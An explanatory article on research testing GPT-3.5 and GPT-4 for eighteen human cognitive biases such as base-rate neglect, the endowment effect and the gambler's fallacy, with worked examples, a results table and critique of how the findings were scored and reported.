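# Cognitive Biases in the Decisions of Large Language Models: Gambler's Fallacy, Overconfidence and Risk Aversion in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

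## What counts as a bias, and how a language model can be tested for one

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgements or choices from a stated standard of correct reasoning. Psychologists have documented such departures in people since the early 1970s, mostly with short written questions that have a tempting wrong answer. Since 2022, researchers have put the same questions to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to see whether they give the same wrong answers. In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar* (2025), Chen, Kirshner and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for 18 of these biases, using both textbook and business wording.

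A bias is a systematic error. Bathroom scales that read two kilos too heavy every morning are biased, whereas scales that read a kilo high one day and a kilo low the next have random error, which averaging over a few weeks removes. Tversky and Kahneman (1974) compared biases in judgment to errors of eyesight in *Judgment under uncertainty*, the article that shaped the field. People judge distance partly by how sharply they see an object, and sharper objects seem closer. This rule usually works, but it leads people to overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on clear days, so the direction of the error is predictable.

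Bias also differs from ignorance. Someone who gets the capital of Kazakhstan wrong has broken no rule of reasoning, so a good bias question supplies the facts needed to answer it. The distinction isn't perfectly clear, since a student who has never studied probability theory also lacks knowledge. But Tversky and Kahneman found that experienced research psychologists, who had certainly studied it, still put too much faith in small samples.

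*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for language models, defines cognitive bias as a systematic, reproducible deviation from answers that a researcher can compute. In news about AI, "bias" usually means prejudice against a social group, but a model without that prejudice could still misjudge probabilities. *CogBias* puts stereotyping in a separate family of biases and tests for it by giving the model an ambiguous story about people from different groups, where the right answer is "Cannot be determined".

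### Three standards of correct reasoning

Before calling an answer biased, a researcher has to say what the right answer would have been. This rational benchmark comes from logic, probability theory or the theory of choice.

A bias is simplest to identify when an answer breaks a rule of logic. In the Linda problem, which Chen and colleagues reused, the reader learns that Linda is 31, outspoken, and was deeply concerned with social justice as a student. The reader then ranks statements about her by likelihood, including that she is a bank teller and that she is a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second statement cannot be more probable than the first, whatever Linda is like.

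Bayes' rule, which prescribes how to revise a probability given new evidence, is the benchmark for another question. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test for it wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. How likely is it that someone who tests positive is ill? The question doesn't include the test's detection rate, so assume it catches every real case. Among 1,000 people, one is ill and tests positive, and about 50 healthy people also test positive. The probability is therefore about 1 in 51, or 2%, rather than the tempting answer of 95%.

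Choices between gambles need a different standard. The expected value of an option is its average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Chen and colleagues offered a choice between lottery A, with equal chances of $5.50 and $4.50, and lottery B, with equal chances of $9 and $1. Both have an expected value of $5. When they raised B's top prize to $9.50, B's expected value rose to $5.25, so anyone who wants the most money on average should then choose B.

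A person need not want the highest expected value. Expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in 1944, gives each outcome *x* a number *u(x)* for how much the chooser values it, and prescribes the option with the highest sum of *p · u(x)*, where *p* is the outcome's probability. If each extra dollar matters less to the chooser than the last, *u* could be the square root of the dollar amount. Lottery A then scores about 2.23 and the improved lottery B about 2.04, so A is the right choice under expected utility even though it is the wrong one under expected value. Whether choosing A counts as a bias therefore depends on which benchmark the researcher picked.

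### Beliefs and preferences

Researchers separate two kinds of task. A belief-based task asks what is true or probable, and it has a correct answer that anyone can work out. A preference-based task asks which option to choose. No fact determines how much a person should like a guaranteed $5, so an answer can be wrong only if it conflicts with the person's other answers or with a goal stated in the question, such as making the most profit.

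*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) uses this division to test twelve language models, with ten belief-based questions and six preference-based ones. One of the preference questions, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, shows how a researcher can catch an inconsistency. First, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between a 50% chance of winning another $1,000 and a certain gain of $500. Most people take the certain gain. Then the same person receives $2,000 and chooses between a 50% chance of losing $1,000 and a certain loss of $500. This time, most people gamble. In both cases, the safe option leaves the person with $1,500 and the risky one leaves an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000, so someone who weighs only the final amounts has no reason to switch.

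Bini and colleagues classify each answer as rational, human-like (the non-rational answer that most people gave in the original experiment) or other. For the question above, they count choosing the safe option both times as rational, the typical human switch as human-like, and choosing the gamble both times as other. The last classification is debatable, because someone who always prefers the gamble is consistent and expected utility theory allows a taste for risk. The scoring therefore depends on the assumption that a rational agent avoids risk. The disease test doesn't have this problem, because its correct answer, 2%, doesn't depend on preferences.

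GPT-4's results also differed between the two kinds of question. It gave mostly rational answers to eight of the ten belief-based questions but mostly human-like answers to three of the six preference-based ones, a difference that a single bias score would hide.

### From undergraduates to language models

Most of the questions go back to the research programme of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who claimed that people replace hard questions about probability with easier ones. For example, when people are asked how likely it is that a man is a librarian, they judge how much he resembles one. Resemblance does not depend on how many librarians there are, so the theory predicts that people will neglect that number.

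They checked this by giving two groups the same personality sketches. One group read that the sketches came from a pool of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and the other read that the pool had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. Both groups judged the probability that each man was an engineer. By Bayes' rule, the odds after reading a sketch are the odds beforehand multiplied by the strength of the evidence in it. That strength is the same for both groups, so it cancels when one divides the first group's odds by the second's. The first group's odds should therefore be (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4, times the second's, but the two groups gave essentially the same probabilities. The comparison reveals this error even though the correct probability for each sketch is unknown.

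Another of their questions was which of two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and one with about 15, has more days on which over 60% of the babies are boys. The correct answer is the smaller hospital, because the share of boys tends to be further from 50% in small samples. Of the 95 undergraduates who answered, 21 chose the smaller hospital, 21 chose the larger one and 53 said the two were about the same, whereas guessing would have spread the answers evenly.

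Half a century later, Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, proposed treating a language model as a participant in such experiments. They first circulated the work in June 2022, months before ChatGPT existed, when GPT-3 was one of the largest models available. They gave it 12 vignettes, short written scenarios that each end in a question. GPT-3 answered six correctly, and its six errors were all common among people. It ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller, and in the hospital problem, described in the 2022 version, it gave the majority's answer of "about equal".

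They didn't conclude that GPT-3 reasons like a person, because the vignettes are famous and its training text may well have included them and their solutions. Small changes to the wording also led GPT-3 to make errors that people would be unlikely to make. In one vignette, 15% of a city's cabs are blue and 85% are green. When asked for the probability that the cab in an accident was black, GPT-3 answered 20%. In another, the task is to choose which of four cards, A, K, 4 and 7, must be turned over to check the rule that a vowel always has an even number on its back. GPT-3 correctly picked A and 7, which most people fail to do, but when the cards were listed as 4, 7, A, K, it picked A and K.

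So Binz and Schulz moved on to problems that a program generates afresh, which the model can't have seen. On more than 13,000 choices between gambles, the largest version of GPT-3 did better than chance and somewhat worse than people. On pairs of problems that Kahneman and Tversky had designed to expose inconsistent choices, it showed three of six human biases. For example, it favoured guaranteed payoffs over slightly better risky ones.

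Many similar studies followed. Stella, Hills and Kenett (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-like models*, credited Binz and Schulz with spurring the use of psychological tests on these models, but argued that the work must extend beyond human biases. The black cab mistake suggests why, since a test built around human mistakes has no category for that kind. By the end of 2024, Tang and Kejriwal (2024), in *Humanlike Cognitive Patterns as Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, had listed thirteen human-like biases and heuristics that researchers had reported in at least one model, and seven that researchers had looked for but not found.

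### What a model does when it answers

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then samples a token, which means picking one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. The same question can therefore get different answers.

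Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. In effect, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. If a model gives "A" a probability of 80% and "B" 20%, those probabilities stay the same at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 they become about 94% and 6%, and at 2 about 67% and 33%. At zero the software always picks the most likely token, which here is "A".

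The same model may give the biased answer in 80% of trials at one temperature and 94% at another. Bini and colleagues used a temperature of 0.5, while Binz and Schulz used zero for the vignettes and 1 for the paired gambles. Many systems also drop the least likely tokens before sampling, so a rare answer may never appear.

The probabilities come from training, which for models like these has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text, which for GPT-3 was hundreds of billions of words from the internet and books. The resulting model continues text well but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI addressed this. A team of 40 contractors wrote examples of good responses, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000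 prompts paired with such responses. Training on examples of instructions and responses is called instruction tuning.

Next, the contractors ranked alternative responses to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model on the rankings to predict which response people would prefer. OpenAI then adjusted the language model so that its responses scored highly with this second model. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People preferred the responses of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the method fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general.

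Human error can thus enter a language model through the pretraining text, which contains people's mistaken reasoning as well as textbooks that explain the mistakes, and through the raters, who may favor an answer for reasons other than its accuracy.

### One call as one participant

In these experiments, researchers usually send each question to the model through a programming interface, in a new call that includes nothing from earlier calls. Bini and colleagues put every question to every model 100 times and treated each call as one participant. Where the original experiment needed two answers from the same person, they put both scenarios in one call and told the model to treat them as separate.

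When a researcher puts the same question to a model a hundred times, the answers vary, so the researcher can count them and run the statistical tests that psychologists run on people. But the variation comes from sampling one model's probabilities. A result that holds across a hundred students with different schooling and habits probably holds for other students too. A hundred calls can show very precisely how the model responds to one wording at one temperature, but not whether it would respond the same way to a rewording. GPT-3's trouble with the reordered cards suggests that a model might not.

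Binz and Schulz left open whether a language model is one participant or many. GPT-3 is a single model, but it learned to imitate text by many people, and the setting of a question can change which kind of text it imitates. When Binz and Schulz moved one task from a casino to an investment fund, GPT-3 more strongly favored the option it had been shown more often, which they interpreted as risk aversion.

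Huang and colleagues instead set the temperature to zero and vary the questions. They give the model each item once with a feature that might trigger a bias and once without it, and measure the bias as the difference between the two answers. This guards against mistaking a quirk of the model for a human-like error. Such quirks are common. When three models newer than GPT-4 compared two items, the choice depended on which came first in 30% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 56% for Llama 3.3 70B and 66% for Qwen2.5 72B. An experimenter who always lists the safe lottery first could easily mistake a tendency to pick the first option for risk aversion.

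### Where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stand in time

GPT-3.5 powered ChatGPT when OpenAI launched it in November 2022, and GPT-4 followed in March 2023. Both had gone through pretraining and RLHF. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%. GPT-4 also got the top mark of 5 on the Advanced Placement statistics exam, which American pupils take for college credit, and GPT-3.5 got a 3. If biases in probability judgement came only from not knowing enough statistics, GPT-4 should have had fewer.

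Both models are now obsolete, and much stronger ones have replaced them, many of which write out long reasoning before they answer. Results from 2023 therefore don't automatically apply to current models. OpenAI never published the two models themselves, so once it withdraws a version, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on it. Its *Deprecations* page set 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and recommended GPT-5 mini or GPT-4.1 mini in its place.

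## The experiment on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4: eighteen biases in three settings

Chen and colleagues collected their data in two rounds in 2023. In the first round, from 31 January to 4 February, they typed their questions into the ChatGPT website, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They held ten separate conversations for each test, so that the answers in one could not influence the next. If a test had several questions, they asked them all in the same conversation.

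In the main round, the researchers used OpenAI's programming interface to query the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They sent every version of every question to each model 30 times, in independent calls. They set the temperature to 1 and didn't exclude unlikely tokens, so rare answers could appear. Their sample code sends only the question, with no role for the model to play and no request to reason step by step. Kirshner puts the total at nearly 8,000 responses in *Managers versus ChatGPT*, an article for general readers.

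The journal published the study in March 2025, when the models were almost two years old.

### One question in textbook and business wording

Each test came in three contexts. The Standard context stayed close to the original psychology question, the Inventory context turned it into a decision about stock or suppliers, and the Operations context covered other parts of running a business, such as production, staffing and maintenance.

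For example, the test for the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they own it, uses essentially the same gamble in all three contexts. In the Standard context, the user is deciding whether to pay $2 to enter a prize draw with a 2.08% chance of winning a prize worth $70. In the Inventory context, a film company can pay $2,000 for a script that has a 2.08% chance of being approved by a censorship board and would earn $70,000 if approved. In the Operations context, a company can pay $2,000 for a ready-made application to a government environmental programme, with a 2.08% chance of a $70,000 profit. The sums in the two business contexts are a thousand times larger than in the prize draw. The $2 ticket has an expected value of 0.0208 × $70, or about $1.46, which is less than its price.

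A second version of each question makes the user the owner. The user now has a free ticket, and a friend offers $2 for it.

In the early round, ChatGPT often replied that it had no personal preferences, so Chen and colleagues asked which option was "better" instead of which it preferred. To get the models to choose in the main round, they ended many questions with a sentence to complete, such as "You [INSERT] buy a ticket for the prize draw."

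### Sorting the answers and testing the differences

The models replied in free text, which Chen and colleagues sorted into categories. For a choice between a safe option and a gamble, the categories were choosing the safe option, choosing the gamble, and explaining the situation but leaving the decision to the user. For questions with a correct answer, the researchers often separated the wrong answer that tempts people from other wrong answers.

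The researchers used an exact binomial test to check whether a model favoured one answer. This test gives the probability of a split at least as lopsided as the one observed if the model chose at a fixed rate, usually 50%. To compare two versions of a question, they used a chi-squared test or, for small counts, Fisher's exact test. Both give the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the wording had no effect. They generally treated probabilities below 0.01 as significant and those between 0.01 and 0.05 as borderline.

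With 30 calls, a model has to give the same answer at least 23 times for the result to differ significantly from an even split at the 0.01 level. Twenty matching answers give a p-value of about 0.10. Chen and colleagues recorded such a result as rational behaviour with a trend towards bias, although it could equally be a moderate bias that 30 calls were too few to confirm.

### The scorecard

The table gives each model's result in the Standard context. "Human-like" means a significant bias in the same direction as people's.

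| Bias tested | People in earlier studies | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Did business wording change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler's fallacy | Alternate too often when inventing coin tosses | Human-like | Human-like, stronger | No |
| Conjunction fallacy | 85% made the error | Human-like | Human-like | GPT-3.5 was near chance in Inventory |
| Availability | Estimates fall as the number of bus stops rises | No bias | No bias | No |
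| Base-rate neglect | 11 of 60 correct | Mostly correct | Always correct | GPT-3.5 was less accurate in Operations |
| Probability weighting | Pay most to remove the last bullet from a gun | Human-like | Human-like | GPT-4 reversed; GPT-3.5 had no clear direction |
| Overconfidence | Too confident | Human-like | Human-like | No |
| Ambiguity aversion | Prefer known odds | Confused answers | Human-like | GPT-4 reversed in Inventory |
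| Risk aversion | Prefer the safer lottery | Leaned towards risk | Human-like | GPT-4's was weaker in Operations |
| Gains and losses | 80% took a sure gain, 8% a sure loss | No clear choice for gains, sure loss | Sure option for both | Both models gambled for gains in Operations |
| Framing | 72% chose the safe programme in terms of lives saved, 22% in terms of deaths | No effect | No effect | No significant change |
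| Anticipated regret | 69% or 35% checked the car, depending on the regret mentioned | No effect | Human-like, stronger | No effect on GPT-4 in Inventory |
| Mental accounting | Prefer a small loss merged into a larger gain | No clear effect | No clear effect | GPT-4 was human-like in Inventory, reversed in Operations |
| Reference dependence | Preference shifts when prices appear as percentages | Human-like | Reversed | GPT-3.5: no effect in Inventory; GPT-4: human-like in Inventory, no effect in Operations |
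| Hyperbolic discounting | Yearly rate falls from 277% to 63% with longer waits | No bias, many wrong sums | No bias | No |
| Endowment effect | 19 of 38 would buy a ticket for $2, 29 of 38 would not sell one | No effect | Human-like | GPT-3.5 was human-like in Operations |
| Sunk cost | Keener to finish a failing project than to start it | No effect | No effect | Borderline effect on GPT-3.5 in Operations |
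| Cognitive reflection | 1.24 of 3 correct | 2.7 of 3 | 3.0 of 3 | GPT-3.5 made more errors |
| Confirmation bias | 12 of 18 checked only confirming cards | Human-like | Human-like, stronger | GPT-3.5 made more errors of other kinds in Inventory |

Chen and colleagues report in their published abstract that GPT mirrored human biases in "almost half" of the experiments. INFORMS, the journal's publisher, wrote "half the tests" in the headline of its press release, *AI Thinks Like Us* (2025), and "nearly half" in the text.

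On the textbook questions of the Standard context, GPT-3.5 was human-like on 6 of the 18 biases and GPT-4 on 9, or 42% combined (15 of 36). With the two business contexts included, the combined share falls to 36%, with 15 of 54 results for GPT-3.5 and 24 of 54 for GPT-4. Also counting borderline results and unequal probability weighting in either direction raises it to 43% (46 of 108). "Half" is therefore accurate for GPT-4 in the Standard context. It is too high for the two models together, and a third or less would be closer for GPT-3.5 alone.

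The remaining results aren't all rational, either. In the test of gains and losses, GPT-4, like most people, preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, which has a higher expected value ($3,200). The only reason this result doesn't count as human-like is that people switch to gambling when they face losses, and GPT-4 didn't.

Some press coverage also misreported which biases appeared. The subheading of Live Science's *AI is just as overconfident and biased as humans can be* lists base-rate neglect and sunk cost among the irrational tendencies common in AI, but the article itself correctly reports that ChatGPT avoided both.

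Chen and colleagues also report that the models were notably consistent across contexts. The table mostly supports this. In 26 of the 36 combinations of model and bias, the result was either human-like in all three wordings or in none of them. Kirshner finds this consistency surprising, given how much the vignettes differ in length and content, and considers it encouraging for managers. But GPT-4's results changed with the wording in six tests, all of which lacked a calculable answer, such as those on ambiguity and regret. A manager with such a question has less reason to be encouraged, since the answer may depend on whether the question is about fruit imports or electronics.

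### Problems that have a formula

Both models did best when they could recognise a problem and apply a known formula to it. The clearest case is the question about a disease that affects 1 person in 1,000 and a test that wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Written out in full, Bayes' rule gives the chance of illness after a positive result:

(1 × 0.001) / (1 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) = 0.001 / 0.05095 ≈ 1.96%

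Base-rate neglect here means ignoring how rare the disease is. When Casscells and colleagues asked 60 people at Harvard Medical School this question in 1978, only 11 answered about 2%. Nearly half answered 95%, and the average answer was 56%. A 2013 repeat of the study had similar results.

GPT-4 answered correctly in all 30 calls and in both business versions, although the one about returned smartphones has flawed wording. In the Standard context, GPT-3.5's odds of a correct answer (correct answers divided by wrong ones) were about 27 times the Harvard group's, which corresponds to roughly 26 correct answers out of 30. Even in the early round, ChatGPT got 7 out of 10 right, and two of its three errors were arithmetic mistakes. In one of these, it wrote the right formula with the right numbers, including the unstated assumption that the test never misses a case, but gave the result as 16.67%.

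GPT-3.5's success on the disease question probably overstated its ability to weigh less familiar evidence, because the question is one of the most familiar problems in statistics teaching. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) compares several versions of ChatGPT with people from earlier laboratory experiments on simple classification tasks, where Bayes' rule again determines the best choice. GPT-3.5 did worse than the people, while GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, was nearly perfect.

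A counting task tested the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The task is to work out how many different ways a bus can stop at exactly *r* of the ten stations on its route. The answer is 10! / (*r*!(10 − *r*)!), which is 45 for two stops, 252 for five and 45 for eight, because choosing eight stations to stop at is the same as choosing two to skip. People find patterns with few stops easier to picture, so their estimates fall as *r* rises.

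Neither model showed this pattern. The median answer was correct in every condition. GPT-3.5 made somewhat more errors with five stops than with two, but no more with eight than with two, so its errors tracked the difficulty of the arithmetic rather than the ease of imagining examples. GPT-4's odds of an error were about an eighth of GPT-3.5's.

ChatGPT's mistakes in the early round differed from those people typically make. In one conversation, it counted the same stations in a different order as a different pattern, so it gave 30,240 as the number of patterns with five stops.

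This test probably cannot reveal the availability heuristic in a language model, because the heuristic is a substitute for calculation and these models calculated the answer. They might still overestimate frequencies that they cannot work out with a formula, such as that of plane crashes, which their training text describes far more often than ordinary deaths.

The cognitive reflection test consists of three short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 cents, not 10. Five machines make five widgets in five minutes, so 100 machines make 100 widgets in five minutes, not 100. A patch of lily pads doubles every day and covers a lake on day 48, so it covers half the lake on day 47, not day 24. Shane Frederick, who devised the test, gave it to more than 3,000 people, and they averaged 1.24 correct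 answers. GPT-3.5 averaged 2.7, and GPT-4 made no errors.

The business versions were harder for GPT-3.5, especially those of the lily-pad puzzle. The Operations version asks when a machine that doubles its output every day, and reaches full capacity on day 12, was at 50%. GPT-3.5 was right only about half the time. In the Inventory version, stock doubles every week and fills the available space in week 48, but the question asks when it filled a quarter of the space. The answer is week 46, so a model that repeated the famous answer of 47 would be wrong. GPT-3.5 was not reliably right here either, though most of its errors were not the ones people tend to make. Chen and colleagues conclude that there is no strong evidence that the models did better on the known puzzles than on the new ones. That is fair for GPT-4, but GPT-3.5 did better on the original lily-pad puzzle than on its business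 versions.

### Past costs and future payments

The sunk cost fallacy is letting money already spent influence a decision. In the Standard context, an airline company has spent $10 million on a plane that radar cannot detect. The project is 90% complete when a competitor launches a faster and cheaper one, and the question is whether the company should spend the last 10% of the budget. In a comparison question, the company has not started on the plane and would spend its last $1 million of research funds on it. The competitor's plane is just as superior in both cases, yet people are more willing to spend the money when the project is nearly finished.

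The models mostly advised against spending the money in either case. Only GPT-3.5 showed any hint of the sunk cost fallacy, and only in the Operations context, where the warehouse was on a transport route that the authorities had just cancelled. It recommended finishing a half-built warehouse in 24% of calls and never recommended building a new one, a borderline difference. Business textbooks routinely advise ignoring sunk costs, and a model could have picked up this rule from its training text without any calculation.

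Another test concerned delayed payments. A person who has won $15 says how much money would make it equally attractive to wait three months, one year or three years. In the usual economic model, a consistent person applies the same yearly interest rate to each wait. Richard Thaler found in 1981 that people apply a lower rate to longer waits, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. They wanted about $30 after three months and $100 after three years, which imply continuously compounded rates of 277% and 63% a year. At the 277% rate, they would have wanted about $61,000 after three years.

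GPT-4 picked an interest rate and generally applied it to all three waits, so it didn't show hyperbolic discounting. GPT-3.5 usually tried to do the same, but it often misapplied the formula and asked for less than $15. In five of ten conversations in the early round, for example, ChatGPT divided by the interest instead of multiplying and concluded that about $14 in a year was as good as $15 today. By the study's definition, GPT-3.5 didn't show hyperbolic discounting either, but its answers were useless for the task, since nobody should accept a smaller payment as compensation for waiting.

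### Ownership, regret and who is happier

GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on the endowment effect. Jack Knetsch and J. A. Sinden ran the original experiment with 76 students in 1984. Half of them could buy a raffle ticket for $2, and 19 of the 38 did. The other half received a free ticket and could exchange it for $2, but 29 of the 38 kept it. If owning a ticket didn't change how much students valued it, about half of this group should have kept theirs.

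Chen and colleagues told the models the chance of winning, which the students had not known. The ticket's expected value was about $1.46, so anyone maximising expected value should refuse to buy it for $2 and should sell it at that price. GPT-3.5 was about equally likely to end up with the ticket in both versions. GPT-4 kept the ticket in every call, yet almost never bought one. It did the same with the film script.

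A tendency to turn down offers could also explain these two results, without any attachment to the ticket, because refusing to buy and refusing to sell both leave things as they are. The Operations context counts against this explanation, because GPT-4 bought the ready-made application there in 73% of calls. It still refused in every call to sell one, which left a smaller but significant gap. GPT-3.5 was less consistent, showing a clear endowment effect in the Operations context and a borderline effect in the opposite direction in the Inventory context.

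The regret test shows how strongly one extra sentence could affect GPT-4. A student is hurrying to a quiz and can't remember locking the car. In the original study, with 164 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, 46% said they would go back and check. The share rose to 69% among those who first imagined how upset they would be if someone burgled the car. It fell to 35% among those who imagined finding the car locked and arriving late for the quiz, although neither thought adds any information about whether the car is locked.

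GPT-3.5 almost always went back to the car, whichever regret the question mentioned. GPT-4 went straight to class in 3% of calls when the question mentioned a burglary, and in 100% when it mentioned the quiz. That is a shift of 97 percentage points, compared with about 35 for the students. The shift was 100 points in the Operations context, which concerned whether to buy augmented-reality headsets now or wait for an upgrade. In the Inventory context, GPT-4 placed a rush order for more stock whichever regret the question mentioned.

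Anticipated regret may be the wrong name for this shift. After seeing a similar one in the early round, Chen and colleagues noted that OpenAI had built ChatGPT to respond to users' suggestions, and that a user who dwells on being late for a quiz may seem to be hinting at an answer. A manager asking for advice has the same problem under either explanation, because the way the manager words a worry determines the recommendation.

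Mental accounting is the habit of treating money differently depending on how one groups it. Chen and colleagues tested it with a question about two shoppers. Mr. A wants a couch, and its price falls from $1,300 to $1,250. Mr. B wants a chair and a couch. The chair falls from $300 to $200, but the couch rises from $1,000 to $1,050. Both men save $50. People tend to think Mr. A is happier, since Mr. B also faces a price rise. When the changes are given as percentages, people tend to switch to Mr. B, whose chair is 33% cheaper while Mr. A's couch is only 4% cheaper. This switch is an example of reference dependence, because it depends on what people compare each saving with.

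GPT-3.5 had no clear favourite when the question gave only dollar amounts, choosing Mr. A 60% of the time. With percentages alone, it chose him 3% of the time, much as people would. GPT-4 chose him more often with percentages (77%) than with dollar amounts (33%). In the Inventory context, where the two men sell goods at a profit or loss, GPT-4 showed both human patterns. In the Operations context, where they pay energy bills, it favoured Mr. B however the question presented the numbers. These results make it hard to predict what GPT-4 would do with a fourth wording.

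The scoring is also questionable. The question is which man was happier, and the right answer depends on how people feel about prices. A model that picks Mr. A could be making the human error or correctly predicting that a human would make it. Models can make such predictions. Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, had 1,100 people make decisions while talking to a chatbot, then had GPT-4 and GPT-5 simulate the participants using their demographic details and transcripts. The simulations closely reproduced the human biases. So a newer model can still give biased answers when its task is to imitate people, regardless of how it answers otherwise.

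### What changed between February and June 2023

Most of GPT-3.5's results were similar in both rounds. Both times it failed the Linda problem and the card task, was overconfident, and showed no sunk cost fallacy, endowment effect or hyperbolic discounting in the textbook wording. Its score on the cognitive reflection test rose from 2.0 to 2.7, mainly because it did better on the lily-pad puzzle, which ChatGPT had solved in only 2 of 10 early conversations. The coin tosses it invented showed no clear overall pattern in the early round but alternated too often in the main one.

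GPT-3.5 showed less evidence of two biases in June than ChatGPT had in the early round. In the early round, ChatGPT advised checking the car in 9 of 10 conversations when the question didn't mention regret, but in 1 of 10 when it mentioned being late for the quiz. In June, mentioning this regret no longer affected GPT-3.5's advice, although it did affect GPT-4's. The early round also gave borderline evidence of framing. ChatGPT chose the safe programme in 7 of 10 conversations when the question was about lives saved, and in 3 of 10 when it was about deaths. Neither model showed a significant framing effect in June.

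OpenAI's updates may not explain the change in results, because Chen and colleagues had also moved from the website to the programming interface, tripled the number of answers and changed how some questions ended. In the early round, ChatGPT saw both frames in one conversation, so its first answer could have affected its second. That round also had only ten conversations per test, so a result like 7 against 3 could easily be chance.

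Anyone who looks the study up may find either of two abstracts. The one that Chen and colleagues posted on SSRN, a site for research drafts, still describes the early results. It lists framing, anticipated regret and the choice of reference point as things that can influence ChatGPT's preferences, and it doesn't mention GPT-4. The journal abstract describes the main round and drops the claim about framing.

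## The gambler's fallacy: writing a random sequence and predicting the next event

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that a chance event becomes less likely because it has just happened. Someone who sees a fair coin land heads five times and thinks tails is due is making this mistake, since earlier flips don't affect the next one and the probability of tails is still 50%. The hot-hand fallacy is the opposite mistake of expecting a streak to continue when each result is independent of the last. The name comes from basketball, where a 1985 study argued that players' apparent scoring streaks were consistent with chance.

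Both mistakes can come from what Tversky and Kahneman called the law of small numbers, the belief that even a short series should look like the long-run average. Someone who believes this thinks a fair coin is more likely to land tails after a few heads. But if the heads keep coming, the same person may decide that the coin is unfair and start expecting more heads. Huang and colleagues credit the economist Matthew Rabin with formally modeling this in 2002, and cite research that found the gambler's fallacy among casino gamblers and judges.

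Chen and colleagues found the gambler's kind of error in both models, and more of it in GPT-4. Coverage of GPT-4's results has confused this error with the hot-hand fallacy. The INFORMS press release refers to the "hot-hand (gambler's) fallacy", as if the two were one bias, and Live Science reports that GPT-4 was more prone to the hot-hand fallacy than GPT-3.5. The confusion may have started with the paper's graphs of these results, which are labelled "Hot hand".

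The task also matters. Stating that coin tosses are independent requires only recalling a textbook fact, and predicting the next toss requires applying it. Writing a sequence that resembles real tosses is harder, because the model has to choose each outcome independently of the ones before it. Chen and colleagues only tested models on writing sequences.

### Fifty tosses from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In the Standard context, the model had to write 50 random tosses of a fair coin as 1s and 0s separated by commas. The business contexts reworded this task. In the Inventory context, a firm stocks an extra 100 units of a product with a 50% probability each day, and the model decides at random on which of the next 50 days to do so. In the Operations context, the firm puts a product on sale with a 50% probability each day. The replies did not always contain exactly 50 items, but they were close to that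 length.

A fair coin is as likely to produce perfect alternation as any other particular sequence of the same length, so an error shows up only as a pattern across many sequences. Chen and colleagues looked for such a pattern using the lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between each item and the next.

This number is easier to understand as a rate of switching. Write heads as +1 and tails as −1, and multiply each toss by the one after it. The product is +1 if the two match and −1 if they differ. If a fraction *a* of the neighbouring pairs differ, the average product is (1 − *a*) − *a*, or 1 − 2*a*. When a sequence has equal numbers of heads and tails, this average is approximately the lag-1 autocorrelation *r*, so:

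*r* = 1 − 2*a*, and therefore *a* = (1 − *r*)/2

Perfect alternation gives −1, switching half the time gives 0, and never switching would correspond to +1. GPT-4's result of −0.339 in the Standard context therefore means it switched about 67% of the time. The table shows the pooled results for 30 sequences per model and context, and the switching rates they imply.

| Context | GPT-3.5: autocorrelation | GPT-3.5: switching rate | GPT-4: autocorrelation | GPT-4: switching rate |
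|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.108 | 55% | −0.339 | 67% |
| Inventory | −0.177 | 59% | −0.418 | 71% |
| Operations | −0.137 | 57% | −0.393 | 70% |

All six results differ significantly from zero, and in every context GPT-4's 95% confidence interval lies entirely below GPT-3.5's. However, the right benchmark is slightly below zero. The calculation compares each toss with the average of its own sequence, so if one toss is above that average, the others must together be below it. As a result, a truly random sequence of *n* tosses has an expected autocorrelation of −1/*n*, which is −0.02 for 50 tosses. A fair coin would therefore produce almost a fifth of GPT-3.5's −0.108. That result still differs significantly from the corrected benchmark, because its confidence interval, −0.161 to −0.054, excludes −0.02.

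GPT-4's bias is much larger than GPT-3.5's. Fifty tosses contain 49 neighbouring pairs, and a fair coin switches in 24 or 25 of them on average. GPT-3.5's rate in the Standard context amounts to about 27 switches, which a fair coin matches or exceeds in more than a quarter of sequences, so a single reply would not reveal the bias. GPT-4's rate amounts to about 33 switches, which a fair coin reaches in only about 1% of sequences.

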